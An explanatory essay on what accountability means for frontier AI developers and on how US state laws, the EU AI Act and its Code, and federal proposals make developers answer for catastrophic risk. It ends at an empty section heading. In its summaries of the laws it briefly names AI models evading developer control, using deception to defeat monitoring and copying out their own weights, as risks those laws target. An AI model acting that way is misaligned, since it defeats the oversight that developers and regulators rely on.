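# How the design of AI regulation affects the accountability of frontier developers

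## What it means to hold a developer accountable

Frontier developers are the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws count a company as a frontier developer once it has used more than 10^26 computing operations on a model. Regulation here means the enforceable rules that legislatures and public agencies make for these companies, such as a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident. Supporters argue that such rules make developers accountable for the risks their models create, including the risk of mass deaths. Critics reply that badly drafted rules, or too many rules, can make developers less accountable. Supporters and critics often mean different things by "accountable."

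A developer can be fairly open about its safety practices, and perhaps careful too, without clearly being accountable for them. For example, a company might publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In it, the company promises to test each new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if the results look bad. It later releases a model with a short statement that the model passed. An outside biologist who suspects that the tests were too easy can read the framework and complain online, but nobody at the company has to reply to her, show her the results or explain the choice of tests, and no official has the power to ask on her behalf. The company can also drop the promise from its framework without facing any consequences.

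### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment on it, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum may be a person, such as a minister, or an institution, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was writing about the European Union, whose institutions were often said to suffer from "accountability deficits". People used the word "accountability" too loosely for anyone to check those claims, so he gave it a narrower meaning, which later writers on AI adopted.

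In practice, accountability has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did, how it did it and what resulted, and gives reasons if something went wrong. The forum questions the actor and may challenge both the information and the conduct. The forum then passes judgment, for example by approving the annual accounts or publicly condemning a policy. For Bovens, an arrangement that lacks any of these stages is not accountability, even if it is useful. Whether an accountability arrangement is good is a separate question.

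Scholars disagree about whether the forum must be able to punish. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He still prefers the broader word "consequences", because "sanctions" would exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs corrected. Consequences can be informal. One of his examples is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public career collapsed because of bad publicity over allegations of nepotism. Consequences can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

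The imaginary developer only partly meets this definition. It supplies information, but it chooses what to include and addresses the public at large, whereas Bovens requires an explanation directed at a specific forum. He counts journalists as a possible forum and accepts an informal sense of obligation, so a company that felt obliged to answer a persistent reporter would come closer. But the imaginary developer answers the biologist only if it wants to, and faces no consequences if it doesn't.

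Bovens wrote about public bodies, but his definition also applies to frontier developers, which are private companies, because it does not require the forum to be the actor's principal, the party that gave the actor its powers. A court, for example, can judge people to whom it never gave any powers. Deciding who the forum should be is harder for a private company. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) addresses the same difficulty with global institutions and separates two models. Under "delegation", those who entrusted the power judge how the holder used it, while under "participation", those affected by the power do. A developer's investors and board fit the delegation model well enough. The people whom a catastrophic failure would hurt are a far larger group with no say at shareholders' meetings, so a regulator, a court or a legislature has to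 act for them if they are to have a forum at all.

### Transparency, responsibility, liability and compliance

Politicians and officials often use transparency as a synonym for accountability. Bovens regards it as a precondition, since a forum cannot question conduct it knows nothing about, but publication alone does not bring scrutiny by any particular forum. A developer can publish hundreds of pages without giving anyone the right to question it. Whether a duty to publish a safety framework makes the company answerable therefore depends on other clauses, such as those that let an official demand the underlying test results or penalise a false statement. Williams, Cloete and colleagues observed in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that governments and other organisations had put much effort into promoting transparent and accountable AI, but that both ideals remained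 fairly abstract.

Moral responsibility can exist entirely within a person. An engineer may worry about what a model could do even though nobody has the standing to question her. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) argues that accountability is distinguished by outside scrutiny, so an agent who answers only to itself is not accountable. Accountability can also exist without moral responsibility. Under strict liability, the law attaches consequences to harm regardless of fault, so a company can have to answer for damage that nobody there was morally to blame for.

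Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay obscures other valuable things, such as answerability. For example, a company can settle a lawsuit on confidential terms without explaining what it did. Novelli and colleagues quote the business ethicist John Kaler, who holds that a purely coercive relation, in which one side can punish and the other need not report anything, has if anything a better claim to be called accountability. Ordinary usage partly supports him, since people do say "hold them accountable" when they mean "make them pay". But a forum that can punish and cannot inquire will have trouble knowing when punishment is due, and this is a serious problem for frontier models because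 they are hard to inspect from outside.

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, which is different from being accountable. A developer that follows a rule nobody monitors is complying but answers to no one, while a developer that breaks a rule, explains itself to a regulator and accepts a fine has been held accountable. Novelli and colleagues nonetheless count compliance among four goals of accountability policies. The others are report (recording and explaining conduct), oversight (gathering evidence and evaluating conduct) and enforcement (deciding what consequences the agent must bear). They argue that lawmakers tend to stress some of these goals and take the rest for granted. AI policymakers have often begun with compliance, agreeing on common standards but leaving oversight and enforcement vague. Novelli and colleagues hold that a regime lacking one of the four goals still counts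 as accountability, though in a surrogate form. Bovens disagrees, and would not call a regime accountability if it lacked questioning or possible consequences. His test is more useful for assessing a statute because it makes a missing part easier to see.

Control is broader still, because it includes the orders, subsidies and prohibitions that legislatures and governments use to steer conduct. Bovens points out that none of these works by making an actor explain itself. A flat ban on training models above a certain size would severely restrict a developer without requiring it to justify anything. How much a rule restricts a developer can therefore vary independently of how much accountability it creates.

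The writers on AI also differ from Bovens on timing. He treats accountability as looking backwards, and classes consulting people before a decision separately, as participation. Novelli and colleagues describe a reactive use of accountability, in which an event triggers explanations and sanctions, and a proactive use, which sets requirements and runs checks beforehand. They judged that the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, leaned towards the proactive use. Purely backward-looking accountability has an obvious defect when the risk is catastrophic, because the developer would have to explain itself only after people had been harmed. The two views still overlap, since Bovens accepts that actors who expect tough questioning adjust their plans in advance. He also mentions parliamentary committees, with Denmark's as a very active example, that can oblige ministers to justify their position before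 they leave for a meeting in Brussels. A developer that had to defend its test results to a regulator before a release would be in much the same situation, because it would be answering for tests it had already run.

### A quality or an arrangement

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) found that American writers tend to treat accountability as a virtue, a good quality of an official or an organisation, close to fairness, openness and a sense of duty. British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholars more often treat it as a mechanism, the arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. The virtue is hard to define, because standards of good conduct differ with the role, the period and the politics of whoever is judging, but it is easy to invoke. Bovens cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick of bills proposed in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006.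 In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had the word "accountability" in their titles, including the Polluter Accountability Act and the Arafat Accountability Act, and most hardly used it again in the text.

The two concepts reflect an argument that the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer had around the start of the Second World War over how to keep civil servants responsible. Finer wanted officials to be subject to correction and punishment, up to dismissal. According to *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens, 2011), he thought clear lines of command and control were the basis of any democratic system of ministerial responsibility. Friedrich put more trust in officials' own sense of responsibility and their loyalty to professional standards. Both positions apply readily to AI. A developer that points to its safety culture and the seriousness of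 its staff is arguing as Friedrich did, while a legislator who wants inspectors is closer to Finer.

Bovens thinks the two men were partly arguing about different things, and that each needs the other's point. A forum cannot judge without some standard of good conduct, and a standard has little effect if nobody can hold an actor to it. Still, the two concepts lead to different findings about the same company. A company lacks accountability as a virtue when it behaves badly, but it can behave impeccably and still lack accountability as a mechanism, because the arrangement for holding it to account is absent or broken. Evidence that a developer tests its models thoroughly therefore doesn't show whether anybody could have made it do so, or could object if it stopped. Lawmakers can create a mechanism by statute, but they can at best encourage a virtue.

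### Too many masters

The political scientist Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, defines accountability more broadly, dividing it into five dimensions. For an AI company, these are transparency (whether it reveals the facts of its performance), liability (whether it faces consequences for failures), controllability (whether it does what the party in charge of it wants), responsibility (whether it follows the rules) and responsiveness (whether it meets the needs of the people it serves). These dimensions can conflict. A developer may have to loosen its own safety rules to give customers the powerful model they are asking for, and one that publishes every test result may give attackers useful details.

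Koppell's main claim is that an organisation becomes less effective when different people expect different dimensions of accountability from it. He called this condition "multiple accountabilities disorder" and used ICANN, the body that administers the internet's address directory, as his case. ICANN drew heavy criticism in its first four years, and conflicting ideas of what accountability required caused problems for its leaders.

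Bovens objected that the typology cannot establish whether a given organisation is accountable, because each of its five concepts is itself an umbrella term, they do not share a scale, and some belong to different categories. Transparency, for example, is a means to accountability, while responsiveness is a way of evaluating conduct. The objection seems right about measurement, but it does not affect the observation about conflict, which Bovens makes in his own terms as the "problem of many eyes". Public bodies face political forums, courts, administrative forums such as auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and social forums such as interest groups, and each wants different information and judges by different criteria. A frontier developer similarly faces legislatures, courts, safety agencies, outside researchers and the press.

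Bovens reviews research on "accountability overload" that takes this worry further. Adding accountability arrangements does not necessarily produce better government. Officials under frequent scrutiny can get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their work, which resembles what scholars of corporate regulation call symbolic compliance. Heavy control can also push people into blame games and defensive routines, and turn an agency into a bureaucracy preoccupied with rules. *Loss of Balance*, a chapter on what it calls accountability's dark side, raises the possibility that too much accountability could be bad for democracy.

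Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, noted that the literature alleged both accountability deficits and overloads but lacked a convincing yardstick for either. Later studies have tested parts of these claims. Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Conflictual Accountability*, surveyed the heads of public agencies in seven countries. The agency heads experienced conflicting accountability demands as a major challenge, and the conflict was associated with important changes in their behaviour, though a survey of this kind cannot establish that it caused them. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, ran an experiment that gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic scenarios varying both the number of forums and the conflict between demands. Both affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate,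 but conflict, which can also arise within a single forum, had the stronger effect.

That result bears directly on AI rules, but regulators reading scenarios are in a very different position from a company deciding whether to release a model, and seeking help may be a sensible response to pressure. If the result carries over, the number of laws or reporting duties is a poor measure of the burden on a developer. Two regulators that accept the same report may add little work, while one that wants both full publication and strict secrecy could leave the developer unable to act. Overlap also has defenders. *Redundant Accountability*, a study of nine Dutch executive agencies, found that the agencies did have to account for the same conduct to several forums. It weighed that burden against possible benefits known from complex systems, such as greater reliability and room for different values. One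 inspector may catch an error that another misses. The strong version of the overload thesis, that more demands yield less answerability, therefore holds only if the demands conflict or take up the attention that a proper answer would need.

Whether an arrangement counts as excessive also depends on its purpose. Bovens distinguishes a democratic purpose (citizens and their representatives control those who act for them), a constitutional one (rival institutions prevent abuse of power) and one of learning (feedback makes an organisation better at its job). An arrangement can serve one purpose well and another badly. In his later article, Bovens reports Thomas Schillemans's research on boards of oversight at independent Dutch agencies. The agency directors sent the boards all major policy documents while decisions were still open and took their advice seriously, so the boards did well on learning.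 They did badly as a check on power because they often came to see matters as the agency did. An expert panel attached to an AI company could easily become a weak check for the same reason.

### Computers as an excuse

Writers on computing started instead from harm and asked why nobody answers for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in 1996, and she revisited them for machine learning with Cooper, Laufer and other colleagues (2022). "Many hands" is the difficulty of attributing blame for an outcome that many people helped to cause. "Bugs" is the developer's excuse that software errors are unavoidable. "Computer as scapegoat" means blaming the machine as if it were a moral actor. "Ownership without liability" describes an industry that keeps the rights to its software but disclaims responsibility for what the software does. One of the cases behind the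 1996 essay was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

All four have counterparts at the frontier. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a customer gives it instructions, so when harm follows, each can blame the others. Developers describe false or dangerous outputs as a known limitation of the technology, much as programmers once spoke of bugs. An AI agent that acts on its own is a more persuasive scapegoat than a radiation machine was. Novelli and colleagues add that opacity has an effect similar to that of many hands, because a bad output may come from biased data, a programming error, misuse or some mixture of these, and often nobody can tell which. Handling the problem poorly produces either a gap, where no one answers for the harm, or a surplus, where procedures pile up inefficiently.

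In large organisations, it is often hard to tell who is responsible for a failure because many people contributed to it. Bovens lists four ways a forum can deal with this problem of "many hands". It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member collectively, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Individual accountability is the fairest but requires the most knowledge of who did what, while collective accountability is quick but usually unjust. Courts and regulators often hold the organisation to account so that they don't have to identify the official responsible, and the same approach underlies a law that places its duties on the developer as a company.

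Another response, from inside the industry, was *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. It proposed an internal audit that follows a system through its development, with documents at each stage, so that a company can catch problems before release and keep a record of its decisions. In Bovens's terms, such an audit creates accountability within the company by making engineers answer to their own management. It can also produce the records that an outside forum would later need, but it does not make the company answer to anyone else. Whether outsiders can check the auditors' work is a separate question.

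Novelli and colleagues went furthest in fitting the general concept to AI. They name three conditions necessary for accountability: the parties recognise the forum's authority, the agent is open to interrogation, and the forum's scrutiny limits the agent's power. They also describe accountability relations by seven features, using the example of a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Lending is the context, the bank is the agent, and the customer is the forum. The bank answers to the customer for its assessment of creditworthiness. Using discriminatory data breaches the standard, a request for an explanation is the process, and a revised decision is the possible implication. The scheme is thorough, but in places they describe accountability as a virtue that AI systems must acquire, which is hard to reconcile with Nissenbaum's warning about treating the computer as a moral actor. Their own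 list of agents contains people and organisations, which is the safer usage for frontier models because the developer answers for the model.

There is no standard vocabulary for accountability in AI. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2022) found that the field used the term in widely varying ways, even as activists and researchers warned of an "accountability gap", or even an accountability crisis, in AI.

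### Five questions to put to any rule

Bovens sorts accountability relations by asking to whom the actor answers, who the actor is, what conduct is at issue and why the actor feels obliged. Novelli and colleagues identify seven features of accountability. For rules on frontier developers, five questions cover most of what both frameworks address. One of the five is only about evidence, because a developer knows much more about its models than outsiders do.

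1. Who must answer? A rule may place the duty on the company, on a named executive or on whoever put the model into a product. If it leaves the matter open, the problem of many hands returns. The question also takes in which companies the rule covers at all.

2. To whom? The forum should be a specific body with the authority and the expertise to ask. "The public" seldom qualifies, since readers cannot compel a reply. Where there are several forums, it matters whether their demands conflict, and a forum that depends on the developer may go the way of the Dutch boards.

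3. About what? A developer might have to account for its published safety framework, its test results, its internal use of a model before release, or an accident. Bovens separates accountability for procedure from accountability for the product. A company that answers only for having followed its own procedure may never have to explain whether the procedure was any good.

4. On what evidence? At one end the forum receives a summary that the company wrote. Further along it can demand the raw results, interview staff, inspect systems or send in an outside auditor. Timing counts as well, because information that arrives after a model has been in use for a year supports a much weaker kind of questioning.

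5. With what consequence? Fines, damages, an order to halt a release and serious damage to a reputation would all do. The forum need not impose any of them itself, provided that some other body can, and they need not follow in every case. But the developer must have reason to expect that a bad answer, or a refusal to answer, will cost it more than a good one.

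## What current laws require of frontier developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted rules aimed at frontier developers. California was the first of the three states to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025, and its duties began on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the original text (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026). The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

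Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit do not begin until January 1, 2028. The National Law Review also lists 2028 as the start date for incident reports, model reports and whistleblower protection, but the enacted text does not delay them.

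The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes the EU's Code of Practice as elaborating on the act by setting out steps a developer can take to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other adequate means that it meets the act's requirements. The EU expected signatories to follow the Code from August 2025, and the European Commission was to begin enforcement a year later.

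### Which companies and which risks

The three states use the same two thresholds. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train a model that will use 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth as much, and applies to models that a company deploys in the EU. European officials can waive the requirements for a model above the threshold. They can also designate smaller models as subject to the requirements, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and codes.

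State law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The EU Code covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation. CSIS concluded that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law.

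### Plans that companies write for themselves

Most of these laws use management-based regulation, which requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. US food regulators use this approach with seafood processors, which have to identify the points at which fish could become unsafe and set their own checks there. A government could instead prescribe a method, such as a particular filter for a chemical plant, or it could limit the plant's emissions and leave the method to the company. Management-based regulation suits activities that companies understand much better than officials do, especially when good practice changes too quickly for detailed rules. But it gives the company a large say in the standard a regulator will later use to judge it.

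SB 53 applies this approach to AI. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the measures it takes to reduce that risk
- its review of those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
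- its use of outside evaluators
- the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to run the model

The legislature left developers to set the thresholds and decide which measures would be enough. A developer could cover all ten subjects with a demanding framework or a lenient one, and the law would hold it to whichever it published. New York and Illinois copied the ten subjects almost word for word. New York's *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) differs in requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them.

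Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The imaginary company from the previous section, which dropped a testing promise without consequences, would now have to give a reason in public, though it would not need anyone's approval. Breaking a promise while it is still in the framework is a violation in all three states.

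An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but argued for a law because not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. CSIS saw the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those close to existing industry practice passed.

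The EU Code is also management-based, but it specifies more of the content. For example, each signatory chooses a "security goal" that names the attackers it will protect its models from. The goal must cover outside attackers other than states, as well as insiders, including a model that copies out its own weights.

### Reports on each model and on internal use

A frontier developer in any of the three states must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The basic report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also give people a way to contact the company, though the company has no duty to answer. The basic report would therefore give the outside biologist who doubted a developer's tests little beyond a way to write to the company.

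Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. Its reporting duty begins a year before its framework duty, so the 2027 reports will have to summarise assessments made under frameworks that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, since California already requires the frameworks.

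The states forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But none of the three acts expressly lets the agency that receives the reports demand the unredacted text or the underlying test results. An attorney general could seek them in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

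Signatories of the EU's Code send a report on each new model to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, before putting it on the market. The Office can also request further information and access to the model for testing. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines warning that companies that have not signed the Code may receive more of these requests, because the Office will know less about how they comply.

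A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the developer uses it, for instance by evading the systems meant to monitor it. All three states therefore require large developers to send a regulator a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule, which the developer can choose in California but the regulator must agree to in New York. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. The regulator therefore learns about risks that the public doesn't, but only through the developer's own summary of assessments it designed.

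### Incidents and whistleblowers

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents. The laws cover four kinds of incident, including a loss of control that causes death or injury and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

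The required state report consists only of the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The EU Code requires considerably more. Its reports must include the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures, which brings them much closer to an explanation in Bovens's sense. The deadlines vary with the harm: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The signatory must also send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

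State officials must review the reports developers send them, and may share them with other parts of government. The public will see only anonymous totals in annual reports, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Readers will probably be unable to tell from these totals which company had an accident.

Employees may know about problems that never appear in an official report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for disclosing certain concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate, but not to journalists.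 Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

Illinois has similar protections and also covers reports made to its emergency agency. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, signatories promise not to retaliate against people who report information about systemic risks to the authorities. Kodama and Chen say that employees with contracts under EU law were due to gain enforceable protection in August 2026.

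### Audits

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and reporting requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework was strict enough.

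The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so they may know less about the company than the auditor does.

California and New York both considered a similar duty. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped its version after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Both states require developers only to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE amendments, has since introduced a New York State Senate bill on third-party verification of developers' compliance with the act.

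The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This testing is different from an audit of the company. The evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and access to the model. The Code recommends allowing at least 20 business days for this work, and it lists versions of the model with most of the safeguards removed as a suitable form of access.

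### Regulators and penalties

Developers send reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. Neither agency specializes in regulating AI. New York is creating a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register, disclose their main owners, name contacts for official inquiries and share the regulator's costs. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

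New York's office has the broadest rulemaking authority. The amended act lets it consider further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident (New York State Senate, 2026), so it could require a report closer to the European one without a new statute. California's emergency office can issue regulations that recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, but SB 53 gives it no comparable power to add duties. Another California department will recommend changes to SB 53's main definitions each year, but they will take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

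Only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties in each state. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents and publish truthfully, but the acts set no civil penalty if they don't. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

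The table below applies the five questions from the previous section to each regime, along with the voluntary federal arrangement described further on.

| Regime and start | Who answers? | To whom? | About what? | On what evidence? | With what consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Frontier developers; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Framework, models, internal use, incidents | Company reports; whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
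| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | As in California | Company reports; more if the office requires it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027; framework and audit 2028) | As in California | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general | As in California | Company reports; whistleblowers; annual audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
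| EU, AI Act and Code (enforceable from August 2026) | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | European AI Office | Framework, models, incidents, a wider set of risks | Company reports; outside evaluators; the Office's own inquiries | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| US federal order (June 2026) | Companies that volunteer | Federal government | Models before release | Access to the model | None for declining |

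### California's next steps

Newsom signed two further bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The system starts on January 1, 2027, and is voluntary for developers, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

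On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out both laws faster. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the order also gave a group of experts two months to advise on stronger rules. The experts were to consider placing verification organisations inside AI companies and having such organisations check the frameworks and reports that developers now write alone. Other proposals were a "kill switch" for shutting down a frontier model in an emergency and a wider definition of reportable incidents. A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 had found that the kill switch had lost support since SB 1047.

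These proposals do not yet bind anyone. In early December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom was planning another order, which would let agencies prepare for new AI safety laws before the legislature passed them.

### The federal position

The federal government has no equivalent of the state laws. Random Lengths News noted in September 2026 that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The Trump administration has mostly tried to limit state rules. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them.

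The administration's position shifted somewhat after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered a mandatory review of the most capable models before release. In June it issued an order that, according to CSIS, only gives companies a voluntary way to offer the government early access. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

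The industry's own moves in September were voluntary too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Their support gave no forum the power to question them or to penalise a company that carried on as before.

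Two proposals in Congress would go further. The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 for a broad federal AI law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) appears to be narrower, covering only frontier oversight. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. They want a uniform national standard in place of differing state laws. According to the National Law Review, the bill's provisions include 24-hour reporting of critical incidents.

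The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework and begin annual compliance audits within a year of enactment. To count as large, a company must, over the previous 36 months, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with high spending and modest revenue could therefore qualify while falling below the states' revenue threshold.

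The bill differs most from the state laws in how it treats "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Federally licensed verification organisations would assess whether these companies had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A developer could fail this assessment even if it fully followed its own framework. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

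## The case that heavy or vague rules weaken accountability

The FRONTIER Act and the proposals before Newsom's experts would require more of developers than any state law does now. Most objections to rules of this kind concern innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), for example, warned that the California bill, which Newsom vetoed that year, would stifle American progress in AI. That might be a good reason to reject a bill, but it doesn't show that the bill would weaken accountability. Other critics make the stronger claim that heavy or vague rules make developers less accountable. They describe several ways this could happen, some much more convincing than others.

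### Time and candour

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made the classic version of the argument in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of American regulators and inspectors in fields such as workplace safety. They called a rule unreasonable if following it would bring little of the intended benefit, or would cost far more than the benefit was worth. A rule that suits most factories can be unreasonable in another, because legislators did not foresee that factory's machines and routines. If the inspector enforces it anyway, safety staff spend their time avoiding citations and put off dealing with dangers that no rule mentions. Resentful managers then do the legal minimum, contest penalties and stop volunteering information. Withholding information directly weakens accountability, because it leaves inspectors with less to ask about.

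In a July letter to California legislators, Anthropic (2024) said that SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident was more likely to distract the people handling the incident than to help, and asked for 15 days. SB 53 later gave developers 15 days, but New York and Illinois kept the 72-hour deadline.

Defenders of SB 1047 thought the burden was small. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), a 72-hour deadline is standard for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz also cited a prediction market that gave an 81% chance that a developer could buy the bill's annual audit for less than $500,000. Few people had traded in that market, but even a much higher price would be small compared with the bill's threshold of $100 million in computing costs per model. Much of the paperwork would also record tests that a careful developer runs anyway. The argument that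 compliance takes up staff time is therefore weak against a duty to keep test results, but stronger against requirements to report the same facts to several agencies in different formats.

Even rules that cost little to follow may make developers less candid. Confidential reporting and protection for honest mistakes help, and SB 53 has some of both. Bardach and Kagan wanted inspectors to use more judgment, for example by overlooking a trivial violation at a company that was dealing with its serious hazards. But this gives officials discretion, which some critics of AI rules see as the main danger.

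### Unclear duties and official discretion

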